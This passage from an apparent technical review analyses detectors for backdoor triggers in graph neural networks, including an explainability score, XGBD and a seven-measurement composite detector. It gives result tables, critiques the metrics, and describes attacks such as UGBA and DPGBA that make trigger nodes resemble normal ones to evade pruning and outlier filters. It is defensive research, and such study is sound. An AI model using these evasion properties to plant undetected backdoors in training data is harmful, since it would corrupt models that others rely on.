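The rule removes all five edges of the small trigger, along with three clean edges. It removes 13 of the large trigger's 15 edges, which may be enough to disable the backdoor.

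The edges of the clean graph in the last row matter about equally, so the rule puts 18 of the 20 into the explanatory subgraph. An explanation that covers nearly the whole graph tends to have high fidelity and an infidelity close to zero, which is the pattern that is supposed to indicate a trigger. Jiang and Li set the number of edges before they compute the explainability score, so this problem affects detection as well as repair. Such a clean graph would cause a false alarm if it were the input being tested, and would raise the threshold for every other graph if it were in the validation set.

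Very uneven masks also need care. A mask with five edges at 0.9 and fifteen at 0.1 has a $c_v$ of 1.15. If the defender clipped this value to 1, the explanatory subgraph would be empty and the repair would delete nothing, even though the trigger stands out very clearly in the mask.

### What Jiang and Li measured

Jiang and Li tested the detector on MUTAG, the AIDS molecules and graphs of Bitcoin transactions. They used integrated gradients as the explainer and two types of graph network, GIN and GraphConv. With triggers of 20% of the average graph size, a density of 0.8 and a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate on MUTAG fell from 0.77 to 0.05. In some other settings it fell to zero.

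To lower the rate from 0.77 to 0.05, the defence had to flag and repair about 94% of the triggered molecules that the model had misclassified. This figure is uncertain because MUTAG is small. If the test used 40 triggered molecules, a rate of 0.05 would mean that two were still misclassified.

The defence lowered accuracy on clean AIDS graphs by 0.04, so it must have flagged at least 4% of them. Lin, Li and Wang (2024) report in *MADE* that undefended backdoored models classify about 96% of clean AIDS graphs correctly. If Jiang and Li's model was similar, the defence raised its error rate on clean graphs from about 4% to about 8%.

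Most of the triggered graphs that escaped detection were sparse. Jiang and Li explain that every edge matters in a sparse graph, so deleting any edge does damage and trigger edges are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Molecules are especially prone to this problem. A connected graph needs at least one fewer edge than it has nodes, and at that minimum, deleting any edge splits the graph in two. Molecules in the AIDS dataset average 15.69 atoms and 16.20 bonds, only about 1.5 bonds above the minimum.

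### XGBD: testing whether a small piece is enough

For XGBD, which filters training data, Guan and colleagues started from Anti-Backdoor Learning, an image method that flags the samples with the lowest training loss. That method relies on models learning triggers faster than ordinary patterns, but on graphs the difference in speed was small. After one pass through the training data, they took the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss. Only 29% of these graphs contained a trigger in the AIDS dataset, and 38% in ENZYMES.

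XGBD tries to widen the gap in four steps.

1. The defender trains a model on the suspect data with a special loss function, the trap loss.
2. An explainer, by default SubgraphX, finds the most important subgraph of each training graph. It may have at most four nodes on MUTAG and AIDS, and six on ENZYMES.
3. The defender adds the direct neighbours of those nodes, along with every edge that touches the original subgraph.
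4. The model classifies this piece alone. If the loss for the graph's given label is 0.00001 or less, the detector flags the graph.

The trap loss aims for a model that fits triggered graphs very well and clean graphs only moderately. For $n$ training graphs it is

$$L_{\text{trap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i - \gamma)^2, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss of graph $i$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its label. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.61. Training pushes the probability up to about this level, and going further makes the trap loss larger again. Guan and colleagues expect triggered graphs to escape the trap because their pattern is so easy to learn.

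The formula does not guarantee this, since it penalises a loss of zero in the same way for every graph. The gradient suggests why a graph that does escape may stay out. Let $p$ be the probability of the given label and $z$ the model's raw score for that label before the scores become probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial(\ell-\gamma)^2}{\partial z} = -2(\ell-\gamma)(1-p)$$

At a probability of 0.3, the gradient pushes the score up with a strength of 0.99. At 0.95, it pulls the score down with a strength of only 0.04, and at 0.99999 the strength is 0.00001. If a strong trigger moves a graph from 0.3 to near certainty in a few large steps, the gradient then barely pulls the score back down.

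The size limit on the explanation also helps separate triggered graphs from clean ones. Four nodes can hold a typical MUTAG trigger, but they should hold only part of the evidence for a clean molecule's label. Adding neighbours in step 3 makes the piece more likely to contain a trigger node the explainer missed. In clean graphs, it also adds more of the evidence for the label, which makes the two groups harder to separate. This effect is probably small in MUTAG, because an atom has about two bonds on average and the piece grows by only a few atoms.

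A loss of 0.00001 or less means a probability of at least 0.99999. If the model gives the target label a probability of 0.999995 when its input is only the trigger and three neighbouring atoms, the loss is 0.000005 and XGBD flags the molecule. A clean molecule whose explained subgraph gets a probability of 0.55 has a loss of 0.60 and is not flagged.

Guan and colleagues report that XGBD remained accurate for a wide range of thresholds below 0.01. However, they chose the threshold after observing that triggered subgraphs had losses near zero and clean ones had much higher losses. A defender who doesn't know which graphs contain triggers cannot make that comparison. Guan and colleagues leave setting the threshold automatically to future work.

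### XGBD's results

Guan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training graphs in MUTAG, AIDS and ENZYMES with three attacks. The first inserted random triggers at random nodes. The second used GNNExplainer to find the most important nodes of each graph and replaced them with a random trigger. The third, from Xi and colleagues, generated a separate trigger for each graph. All the models were GINs.

| Dataset and attack | XGBD accuracy | XGBD AUC | Anti-Backdoor Learning AUC | Explainability score AUC |
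|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, random | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| MUTAG, important nodes | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MUTAG, generated | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| AIDS, random | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| AIDS, important nodes | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| AIDS, generated | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| ENZYMES, random | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| ENZYMES, important nodes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
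| ENZYMES, generated | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

XGBD's accuracy is 0.92 to 0.98, but flagging nothing would give 0.90. In a set of 100 graphs with ten triggers, an accuracy of 0.93 could mean that XGBD found only three triggers with no false alarms, or all ten with seven false alarms.

AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. XGBD had the highest AUC on MUTAG and ENZYMES against every attack. On AIDS, Anti-Backdoor Learning, which uses only the training loss and no explanations, did better than XGBD against random and generated triggers and equally well against triggers at important nodes.

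Guan and colleagues also plotted the loss of explanatory subgraphs. The loss was below 0.005 for every triggered subgraph and above 0.005 for over 99% of the clean ones. This separation would give an AUC above 0.99, so the plot shows a more favourable case than any of the nine averages in the table.

XGBD tests which of its parts matter by adding them one at a time. The result for the full version matches the one for random triggers on MUTAG.

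| Version | Accuracy | AUC | Standard deviation of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss only | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| With an explainer | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| With an explainer and neighbours | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Full XGBD, with the trap loss | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

The explainer accounts for 0.11 of the 0.13 gain in AUC. The neighbours and the trap loss add 0.01 each, far less than the variation between runs. They may help accuracy more. The trap loss coincides with a rise in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.98, but that is also small compared with the variation between runs. These results are good evidence that explanations help on MUTAG, but weak evidence that the rest of the design does.

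The choice of explainer mattered most on the other two datasets. Against random triggers, XGBD reached these AUC values:

| Explainer | MUTAG | AIDS | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| PGExplainer | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

PGExplainer, the fastest of the three explainers, performed best on AIDS and worst on ENZYMES. With it, XGBD overtook Anti-Backdoor Learning on AIDS against random triggers, but not against generated ones, where XGBD's AUC was 0.77. For GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the AUC values for the two attacks other than random triggers are the same on ENZYMES as on MUTAG to two decimal places. This may be a copying error, so the results for random triggers are safer to compare.

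On MUTAG, Guan and colleagues also varied the trigger's size from 15% to 40% of the graph and its density from 0.5 to 1.0. XGBD worked across both ranges, and its results became more stable as the triggers grew larger and denser.

### Later measurements of both detectors

In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the explainability score did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.66. Its AUC was 0.61 on MUTAG with random triggers. Jiang and Li reported that attack success fell from 0.77 to 0.05 on the same dataset with the same kind of trigger.

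Downer and colleagues tested both detectors against random triggers in 544 attack configurations, with 20% of the training graphs poisoned. The average F1 was 0.537 for the explainability score and 0.608 for XGBD. The results varied widely between datasets, which included DBLP (citation networks) and two IMDB datasets (networks of actors who appeared in films together).

| Dataset | Edges per node | Explainability score F1 | XGBD F1 |
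|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1.1 | 0.421 | 0.789 |
| AIDS | 1.0 | 0.576 | 0.708 |
| PROTEINS | 1.9 | 0.544 | 0.631 |
| DBLP | 1.9 | 0.708 | 0.347 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 4.9 | 0.435 | 0.566 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 5.1 | 0.814 | 0.705 |

At a poisoning rate of 20%, flagging every graph gives an F1 of 0.33, so XGBD was almost useless on DBLP. If 20 of 100 graphs are triggered, a detector with an F1 of about 0.53 might catch 12 of the triggered graphs and raise 13 false alarms, while one with an F1 of 0.61 might catch 14 and raise 12. Either detector could help a person decide which graphs to inspect, but both miss too many triggered graphs to make a training set safe.

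Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *No Matter What You Do*, measured how filtering affects the backdoor itself. They used each detector to filter training data with a 5% poisoning rate, trained a new model on what was left and attacked it. The results match their experiments on the AIDS dataset, where attacks succeeded almost every time without a defence.

| Attack | No defence | After filtering by explainability score | After filtering by XGBD |
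|---|---|---|---|
| Random triggers | 95.8% | 26.6% | 17.2% |
| Generated triggers | 99.0% | 52.0% | 32.3% |

Ordinary mistakes by the model explain only a little of the remaining attack success, since Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' own defence, which makes a backdoored model unlearn its trigger, brought the rates down to 6.6% and 2.0%. They point out that a few missed samples are enough to plant a backdoor. They trained on 80% of the 2,000 graphs in AIDS, so a 5% poisoning rate means 80 triggered graphs, and a filter that caught three quarters of them would leave 20. Filtering also removed useful data, and accuracy on clean graphs fell from 97% to between 90% and 92%.

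All three sets of measurements come from papers that propose a competing defence, and in each paper the new defence did better overall than the old ones. The researchers had more reason to tune their own methods than other people's. Even so, Guan and colleagues, Downer and colleagues, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues agree that the explainability score is the weaker of the two detectors on average.

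### Why the results differ

The studies did not all use the same explainer. Jiang and Li used integrated gradients in their experiments, but Guan and colleagues tested the explainability score with GNNExplainer and described this as the original setting. Downer and colleagues also used GNNExplainer, with their own version of fidelity and infidelity.

The change of explainer could matter. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of computing the importance scores they use to guide unlearning. Against random triggers, the attack success rate after unlearning was 6.8% with integrated gradients and 17.0% with GNNExplainer. Against generated triggers, the rates were 3.6% and 8.8%, respectively. The researchers suggest that gradients measure the model's response to a trigger more directly than masking does.

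Lin and colleagues found that the largest gradients clearly marked the trigger patch in a poisoned image, but in poisoned graphs, gradients were almost as large at clean nodes as at trigger nodes, perhaps because message passing quickly mixes information from the two. They examined plain gradients, so integrated gradients might do better. Computing the explainability score with both explainers on the same backdoored models would test this directly.

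The explainer is unlikely to be the whole reason. With GNNExplainer on MUTAG with random triggers, XGBD had an AUC of 0.93, while the explainability score had 0.61. GNNExplainer evidently found enough of the triggers for XGBD to work. The two models differed in training, but the trap loss added little to AUC in the step-by-step test. The score itself is therefore a likely cause, including the rule that gives clean graphs with flat masks a very large explanatory subgraph.

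A badly chosen threshold can explain why the explainability score had an accuracy of only 0.44 on MUTAG with random triggers, but not a low AUC, which covers all possible thresholds. Since 10% of the graphs were poisoned, misses account for at most 10 of the 56 errors per 100 graphs, so the detector must have flagged at least half of the clean graphs. That should hardly ever happen if the threshold is the highest score in a representative clean set. Guan and colleagues took their validation graphs from the test data but used the detector on training data. A model is usually more confident about graphs it has trained on, so removing the explained edges can lower its predicted probabilities more for those graphs. Jiang and Li designed the detector for new inputs, where this mismatch does not arise.

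F1 depends on the threshold. The average F1 of Downer and colleagues' composite detector against random triggers fell from 0.795 to 0.389 when they moved the thresholds from the 25th and 75th percentiles of the clean scores to the extremes. Jiang and Li's rule also sets its threshold at the extreme. XGBD's fixed threshold of 0.99999 may be too strict for some models. Guan and colleagues chose it for GINs trained for 100 epochs, while Downer and colleagues tested three types of network of many sizes. A less confident model may never give a subgraph a probability that high, and XGBD would then flag nothing.

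The strength of the triggers also differed. Downer and colleagues used triggers of 2 to 12 nodes with densities of 1%, 50% and 100%, and the attacks succeeded only about two thirds of the time on average. At a density of 1%, a random 12-node trigger has, on average, fewer than one edge among its 66 node pairs. Since the trigger replaces the existing edges among its nodes, it consists mostly of missing edges, which an explainer that scores only the edges in the graph cannot identify. Weak triggers are also less dangerous, and Downer and colleagues found that stronger attacks tended to be easier for their detector to catch. An average over all configurations therefore understates how well a detector does against the most dangerous attacks.

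The same trigger can have different effects in different models. Jiang and Li trained a small model with 4,611 parameters, and its attack success rate was still low when its accuracy on clean graphs peaked. An owner who stopped training at that point would have avoided most of the backdoor's effect. In a model with 27,973 parameters, the attack success rate and clean accuracy rose almost together.

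Differences in which graphs researchers count may also explain part of the gap between Jiang and Li's results and the later ones. The attack success rate covers only graphs from other classes, whereas studies of filtering count every triggered training graph, including any that already had the target label and so contain no conflicting evidence. A detector could miss many of these target-label graphs and still stop most attacks at the screening stage.

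Much of XGBD's apparent decline comes from new datasets. At a poisoning rate of 10%, its accuracy of 0.98 on MUTAG corresponds to an F1 of about 0.9, and its accuracy of 0.93 on AIDS to an F1 between 0.46 and 0.74, depending on how the errors divide into misses and false alarms. Downer and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.789 on MUTAG and 0.708 on AIDS, though their higher poisoning rate favours F1. The average of 0.608 is low mainly because XGBD did worse on PROTEINS, DBLP and IMDB-BINARY, which Guan and colleagues had not tried. DBLP graphs have only about ten nodes, and each node has nearly four neighbours. If the explanation has four nodes, adding their neighbours may restore most of the graph, so the test no longer isolates a small piece.

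XGBD also seems to need a classification task that is hard without the trigger. Its AUC against random triggers was 0.78 on AIDS and 0.96 on ENZYMES. On AIDS, where models classify about 96% of clean graphs correctly, a few atoms may be enough for a confident prediction even in a clean molecule. On ENZYMES, undefended models in Lin and colleagues' experiments averaged only 36% accuracy, so a near-certain prediction is suspicious.

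Selecting graphs by training loss alone partly follows the same pattern. Lin and colleagues used Anti-Backdoor Learning against generated triggers at a poisoning rate of 10%, and it found 34% of the triggered graphs on AIDS and 93% on ENZYMES. But it found 90% on PROTEINS and only 10% on PROTEINS_full, a related dataset on which the models were about equally accurate. Guan and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on ENZYMES with the same attack and poisoning rate, and their detection accuracy of 0.88 implies that it found about 40% of the triggered graphs. Details of training can evidently change a detector's results as much as the choice of detector does, whether or not the detector uses an explainer.

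## Detection by seven measurements of the explanation process

Neither single-score detector worked on every dataset. XGBD did well on MUTAG and badly on DBLP, while the explainability score did the reverse. Downer and colleagues responded with a composite detector, which takes seven measurements of each graph and flags the graph if enough of them look suspicious. Their paper first appeared in 2024, and a journal version with more attacks followed in 2025.

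The detector filters training data. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs GNNExplainer on the training graphs and on a clean validation set, and looks for training graphs that differ from the clean ones. GNNExplainer takes almost all the computing time, because the measurements require only simple arithmetic on its output.

GNNExplainer can explain either the label the model predicts or a label the user specifies. Downer and colleagues use the label recorded in the training data, which for most triggered graphs is the target label. If an attack is weak and the model still classifies a triggered molecule as mutagenic, an explanation of that prediction will highlight ordinary atoms, but an explanation of the recorded label, "not mutagenic", can still highlight the trigger. A defender who screens new inputs has no recorded label and can explain only the prediction.

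### Measurements of the prediction and the subgraph

Prediction confidence is the probability the model assigns to its predicted label. A strong trigger should push this probability close to 1, whereas the evidence in a clean graph is often weaker or mixed.

The explainability score, fidelity minus infidelity, should be higher for triggered graphs for the reasons Jiang and Li gave. The first version of the paper includes a coarse form of this score, based only on whether the model's label matches the recorded one. Fidelity is 1 if removing the explanatory subgraph changes whether they match, and 0 otherwise. Infidelity is 1 if keeping only the subgraph changes whether they match, and 0 otherwise. A single graph can therefore score only −1, 0 or 1. If more than a quarter of the clean validation graphs score 1, their 75th percentile is also 1, and no graph can exceed it, so the measurement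 would never contribute to detection. Scores based on probabilities largely avoid this problem.

Connectivity describes how closely the nodes of the explanatory subgraph are linked. A trigger sits in one place, so an explanation that finds it should be compact, while the evidence for a clean label may be spread over several parts of the graph. For example, five of the six atom pairs are linked in an explanation consisting of a typical four-atom trigger, compared with only two of six in one consisting of two separate bonds in a clean molecule.

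Two further measurements use the degree of each node, which is its number of edges. One is the variance of the degrees in the whole graph, the only one of the seven measurements that does not depend on the model or the explainer. For example, a clean molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds might have four atoms of degree 1, six of degree 2 and eight of degree 3, which gives a variance of 0.62. If a trigger adds five edges among four of these atoms and raises their degrees from 1, 2, 2 and 3 to 4, 5, 4 and 5, the variance rises to 1.40.

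The other is the variance of the degrees within the explanatory subgraph, which is harder to predict. If the explanation is exactly the five-edge trigger, the degrees are 3, 3, 2 and 2, with a variance of 0.25. A chain of five bonds from a clean molecule has almost the same variance, 0.22. But if the explanation also includes a chain of three clean atoms attached to the trigger, the variance is 0.78. In this example, the measurement works better when the explainer includes some clean atoms than when it isolates the trigger.

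### Measurements of the explainer's loss curve

The last two measurements, the elbow and the curvature, come from GNNExplainer's loss curve. The loss usually falls quickly at first and then levels off. The elbow is the point where the fast fall ends, and the curvature describes how sharply the curve bends.

If a few edges control the prediction, GNNExplainer should find them quickly. The loss for a triggered molecule might drop from 2.0 to 0.2 in 20 iterations and then stay flat, which gives the curve an early, sharp elbow. In a clean molecule, many edges each contribute a little, so the loss might fall gradually over 60 iterations.

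*LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in node classification, where the training loss of backdoored nodes converges early. The timing of that convergence reflects how fast the model learns the trigger. The elbow instead measures how fast an explainer finds the trigger in a trained model, so it could be informative even when the model learned triggered and clean graphs at similar speeds.

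With small random triggers, however, the loss-curve measurements sometimes moved in the opposite direction from what Downer and colleagues expected. They suggest that a small trigger is hard for GNNExplainer to pick out, so it fits the clean parts of the graph instead. A defender who flags only early elbows would miss these graphs.

Their solution is to measure how far a graph lies from the clean validation graphs:

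$$d = \frac{|m - \mu_{\text{clean}}|}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $m$ is the elbow or curvature of the graph, and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that measurement in the clean validation set. Suppose the clean elbows have a mean of 60 iterations and a standard deviation of 10. Elbows at 35 and 80 then have distances of 2.5 and 2.0. If the clean values follow a normal distribution, three quarters of them have a distance below 1.15, so both graphs are unusual.

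The formula in the first version has no absolute value, so the conversion would shift and rescale every value in the same way. The same graphs would remain beyond the percentile threshold, and detection would not change. The distance has to ignore the sign to catch deviations in both directions.

For random triggers, the distance form worked better than the raw values for both the elbow and the curvature, especially when the triggers were small. For triggers trained to mislead GNNExplainer, the distance form helped with the elbow but not the curvature.

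### Combining the measurements

The threshold for each measurement is the 75th percentile of its values on the clean validation set if triggered graphs are expected to score higher, and the 25th percentile if they are expected to score lower. A graph is positive on a measurement if its value is above the threshold in the first case or below it in the second. The detector flags the graph if at least $k$ of the seven measurements are positive, and Downer and colleagues recommend a $k$ between 2 and 4.

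These are loose thresholds, because each measurement is positive for about a quarter of clean graphs. If the seven measurements were independent, the share of clean graphs with at least $k$ positives would be

$$\sum_{j=k}^{7} \binom{7}{j}\, 0.25^{\,j}\, 0.75^{\,7-j}$$

This comes to 87% for one positive, 56% for two, 24% for three, 7% for four and 1.3% for five.

The measurements are not independent. The elbow and the curvature come from the same loss curve, and a single unusual cluster of atoms can affect connectivity and both degree variances. If all seven were positive for exactly the same clean graphs, the detector would flag 25% of clean graphs whatever the value of $k$.

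A clean graph has 1.75 positives on average (7 × 0.25), which limits the detector's false alarm rate however the measurements depend on each other. The rate must lie between 12.5% and 87.5% if the detector requires two positives, and between zero and 58% if it requires three. The defender can estimate the rate more precisely by applying the full rule to clean graphs and counting how many it flags.

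With a higher percentile threshold, the detector can require fewer positive measurements to flag a graph. Downer and colleagues looked for the best required number, $k$, at each percentile. For triggers in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of an edge, the best $k$ was five at the median, three at the 75th percentile and one at the 95th. If the measurements were independent, these settings would flag 23%, 24% and 30% of clean graphs. Across all the percentiles they tried from the 50th to the 95th, the best settings would flag between 20% and 52%. Settings with such high false alarm rates are best only if triggered graphs are common among the graphs the detector scores.

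### Tests on six datasets

The tests used the MUTAG, AIDS, PROTEINS, DBLP, IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI datasets with GCN, GIN and GAT graph networks. A GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The models in the first version had two to four layers and trained for 150 to 600 epochs. The attacker poisoned 20% of the training graphs.

The simplest of the six attacks used random triggers, generated by three standard methods for making random graphs. A motif attack used small connection patterns like those that recur in real graphs, and an attack called TRAP used triggers meant to transfer from one model to another. The clean-label attack followed the one in Xu and Picek's *Poster* (2022). The other two attacks used an explainer, one to place the trigger and one to train it.

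Many of the attacks were weak, with average success rates often between 0.55 and 0.77. When an attack fails, the trigger has little influence on the prediction, so there is little to detect with most of the seven measurements. Such a graph still counts as a miss in the F1 score if the detector does not flag it. The composite detector also did better with larger triggers.

For random triggers, the best average F1 in the journal version was 0.809, well above the 0.608 of XGBD and the 0.537 of the explainability score. For the clean-label attack, it was 0.828. The first version, which covered 529 random attacks on five of the datasets, gives F1 for each number of positives:

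| Dataset | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.555 | 0.722 | 0.876 | 0.906 |
| AIDS | 0.757 | 0.815 | 0.813 | 0.671 |
| PROTEINS | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.830 |
| DBLP | 0.731 | 0.756 | 0.717 | 0.586 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.695 | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.557 |
| All | 0.718 | 0.782 | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The best number of positives was four on MUTAG, three on PROTEINS and two on the other datasets. A defender who does not know which graphs contain triggers cannot choose the best number for a new dataset. With three positives on every dataset, F1 ranged from 0.648 on IMDB-BINARY to 0.908 on PROTEINS.

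IMDB-BINARY was the hardest dataset even though its triggers were large. Downer and colleagues needed triggers of size 26 to 36 for effective attacks there, and the graphs average only about 20 nodes. If size means the number of nodes, these triggers were bigger than a typical graph, whereas the measurements are meant to detect a small, compact part that controls the prediction.

The composite detector's advantage over a single score also depended on the dataset. On PROTEINS, its F1 was 0.908, against 0.631 for XGBD. On DBLP, its best F1 was 0.756, only slightly above the explainability score's 0.708. In a later test with 20 clean validation graphs instead of 50, the composite detector scored 0.63 on DBLP with three positives, below the explainability score alone. On IMDB-MULTI, it scored 0.84 in the same test, against 0.814 for the explainability score.

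Individual measurements varied even more. Connectivity was the worst of the seven on PROTEINS and the best on IMDB-BINARY. In one attack on AIDS and one on PROTEINS, prediction confidence and the degree variance of the whole graph separated triggered from clean graphs well, while the explainability score did not. This variation is a good reason to use several measurements, because a defender cannot know in advance which one will work.

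### How many of the scored graphs contained triggers

If a share $p$ of the scored graphs have triggers, a rule that flags every graph has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. When $p$ is 20%, its F1 is 0.33, and the composite detector looks far better than this rule. But the accuracy figures in the journal version imply that $p$ is much higher.

When the detector requires all seven measurements to be positive, it flags almost no graphs. It classifies clean graphs correctly but misses nearly all the triggered ones, so its accuracy is roughly the share of clean graphs. If 20% of the graphs had triggers, accuracy would be about 0.80. The reported accuracy is 0.532 for random triggers and 0.129 for the clean-label attack.

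| Attack | Accuracy with seven positives | Implied share with triggers | F1 of flagging everything | Best average F1 of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.532 | 47% | 0.64 | 0.809 |
| Clean-label | 0.129 | 87% | 0.93 | 0.828 |

The implied shares are inferred from the accuracy figures, and for random triggers two other details support the inference. The first version plots the measurements for several attacks, using 30 clean and 30 triggered training graphs per plot in addition to the 50 validation graphs. This gives a share of 50%, close to the 47% in the table. Sampling equal numbers would also save time. GNNExplainer took about six seconds per graph in Guan and colleagues' tests, so explaining all 5,000 DBLP graphs for a single attack would take over eight hours.

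The F1 values when one positive measurement is enough to flag a graph also suggest that more than 20% of the scored graphs had triggers. Each measurement is positive for about 25% of clean graphs, so at least 25% of clean graphs must have one or more positives. If 20 of 100 scored graphs had triggers and the detector caught them all, it would also flag at least 20 of the 80 clean graphs. Precision would then be at most 50%, and F1 at most 0.67. The reported average F1 is 0.718 for random triggers and 0.694 for the attack trained to mislead the explainer. A 20% share could produce these averages only if clean training graphs looked less suspicious than clean validation graphs. The opposite is more likely for prediction confidence, because models tend to be more confident about graphs they have trained on.

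The share of scored graphs that contained triggers may have differed between datasets. On MUTAG, F1 was 0.555 when one positive measurement was enough to flag a graph. If half the graphs had contained triggers, flagging every graph would have given 0.67, so the share on MUTAG was probably below half.

The 87% for the clean-label attack is harder to explain. This attack puts all its triggers into the target class, so scoring only graphs with the target label would raise the share of poisoned graphs, but only to 40% if 20% of all graphs are poisoned and the dataset has two equally large classes. Either the sample contained very few clean graphs, or the accuracy figure doesn't have its usual meaning.

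For random triggers, the detector's F1 of 0.809 beats the 0.64 that comes from labeling every graph positive when 47% of them have triggers. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that labeling everything positive is the best strategy for a classifier with no information, so the detector's score requires information about which graphs have triggers.

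For the clean-label attack, an F1 of 0.828 does not show whether the detector is better than random guessing. When 87% of the graphs are triggered, a detector that flagged 79% of the graphs at random would get the same score. So would a useful detector that caught 73% of the triggered graphs and flagged 24% of the clean ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models as judges, notes that a judge can likewise get a high F1 while performing poorly on negative cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of triggered and clean graphs classified correctly, would distinguish the two detectors, with 0.50 for the random one and about 0.75 for the useful one.

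If Downer and colleagues tested the two older detectors on the same mix of graphs, both had an average F1 below the 0.64 that comes from flagging every graph. XGBD still had an F1 above 0.64 on MUTAG, AIDS and IMDB-MULTI, as did the explainability score on DBLP and IMDB-MULTI.

### Detection when triggers are rarer

A high share of triggered graphs also explains why the loose settings performed best. When half of the graphs have triggers, a detector can flag many clean graphs and still have reasonable precision. Lipton and colleagues derived that, for a detector that gives every graph a well-calibrated probability, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1. If the best F1 is 0.80, the detector should flag any graph with more than a 40% chance of containing a trigger, including some that are more likely to be clean.

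The averages in the first version allow a rough estimate of recall. The table assumes that half of the scored graphs had triggers and that the seven measurements are independent on clean graphs, neither of which is exactly true.

| Positives required | Clean graphs flagged | Reported F1 for random triggers | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 0.782 | about 100% |
| 3 | 24% | 0.794 | 82% |
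| 4 | 7% | 0.696 | 57% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.460 | 30% |

Requiring two positive measurements gives almost the same F1 as requiring three, but a very different false alarm rate. A defender who compared only F1 would hardly notice that one rule discards more than half of the clean data.

With three positives, a detector with these rates would perform as follows at other shares of triggered graphs:

| Share with triggers | Precision | F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
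|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 46% | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The detector always does better than flagging every graph, but when 5% of graphs are triggered, about six out of seven alarms are false. In a training set of 1,600 graphs with 80 triggered ones, it would catch about 66 of the triggered graphs, miss about 14, and discard about 370 clean graphs, nearly a quarter of the clean data. The model might still end up backdoored by the triggered graphs that remain. The detector would also discard nearly a quarter of a training set that nobody had attacked.

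A defender can avoid this by setting a limit on false alarms. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), a paper on defending node classification, suggests choosing the smallest threshold that keeps the false alarm rate on clean data below a chosen ceiling, and rechecking the rate if the data change. The paper also tested its defence on clean graphs. On the citation network PubMed, the defence flagged 0.0155% and 0.0127% of the nodes in two of the three classes and none in the third. Detecting backdoored nodes in one large graph is a different problem from detecting backdoored whole graphs, so these rates are not a fair target for the composite detector, but the same way of choosing a threshold would work for both.

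If the seven measurements were independent, a composite detector that required four positives would flag 7% of clean graphs, so keeping that rate to at most 5% would require five. Recall would then fall to around 30%. The detector might still help someone decide which graphs to inspect by hand, but it would leave most of the triggers in the training set.

The clean validation set also has to be large enough to check the ceiling on the false alarm rate. Downer and colleagues found that 20 validation graphs gave F1 scores comparable to those with 50, which is plausible because 20 graphs are enough to roughly estimate a 75th percentile. Confirming a low false alarm rate takes more graphs. If the full rule flags none of 50 new clean graphs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false alarm rate is still almost 6%, and with 20 graphs it is 14%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a defender would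 need about 300 clean graphs with no false alarms, which is more graphs than MUTAG contains.

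## Detecting and removing triggers in node classification

The detectors covered so far score separate graphs. In node classification, the defender has to find a few tampered nodes within one large graph. The trigger usually consists of new nodes that the attacker links to an existing node, the victim.

Repair is easier in node classification than in graph classification. A victim node keeps its own features and links, so cutting the trigger's links restores the original graph. Edge deletion, which Jiang and Li used to repair whole graphs, therefore does little damage here if it removes the right edges. In a molecule, by contrast, the standard trigger overwrites some of the original bonds, and deleting the trigger cannot bring them back.

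Finding those edges is harder because poisoned nodes are rare. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* includes attacks on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, with only 565 victims, about 0.4% of the nodes in the training graph. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 1,350 clean nodes, more than twice the number of victims.

### Triggers that resemble normal nodes

Early triggers had unusual features, and two simple filters could remove many of them. Similarity pruning cuts edges between nodes whose features differ greatly. Outlier detection trains a model to reproduce each node's features and removes the nodes it reproduces badly.

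UGBA, the attack from *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, uses clustering to pick a few representative victim nodes. It trains its trigger generator to give the trigger nodes features similar to the victim's, so similarity pruning does not remove the edge connecting the trigger to the victim.

DPGBA, a 2024 attack, uses adversarial training to make the features of trigger nodes follow the same distribution as those of normal nodes. This also protects the trigger from outlier detection.

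The table gives attack success rates on OGB-arxiv from *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*. GTA, an attack by Xi and colleagues, generates a separate trigger for each victim but is not designed to hide it.

| Attack | No defence | Similarity pruning | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 93.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 99.0% | 99.4% | 1.7% |
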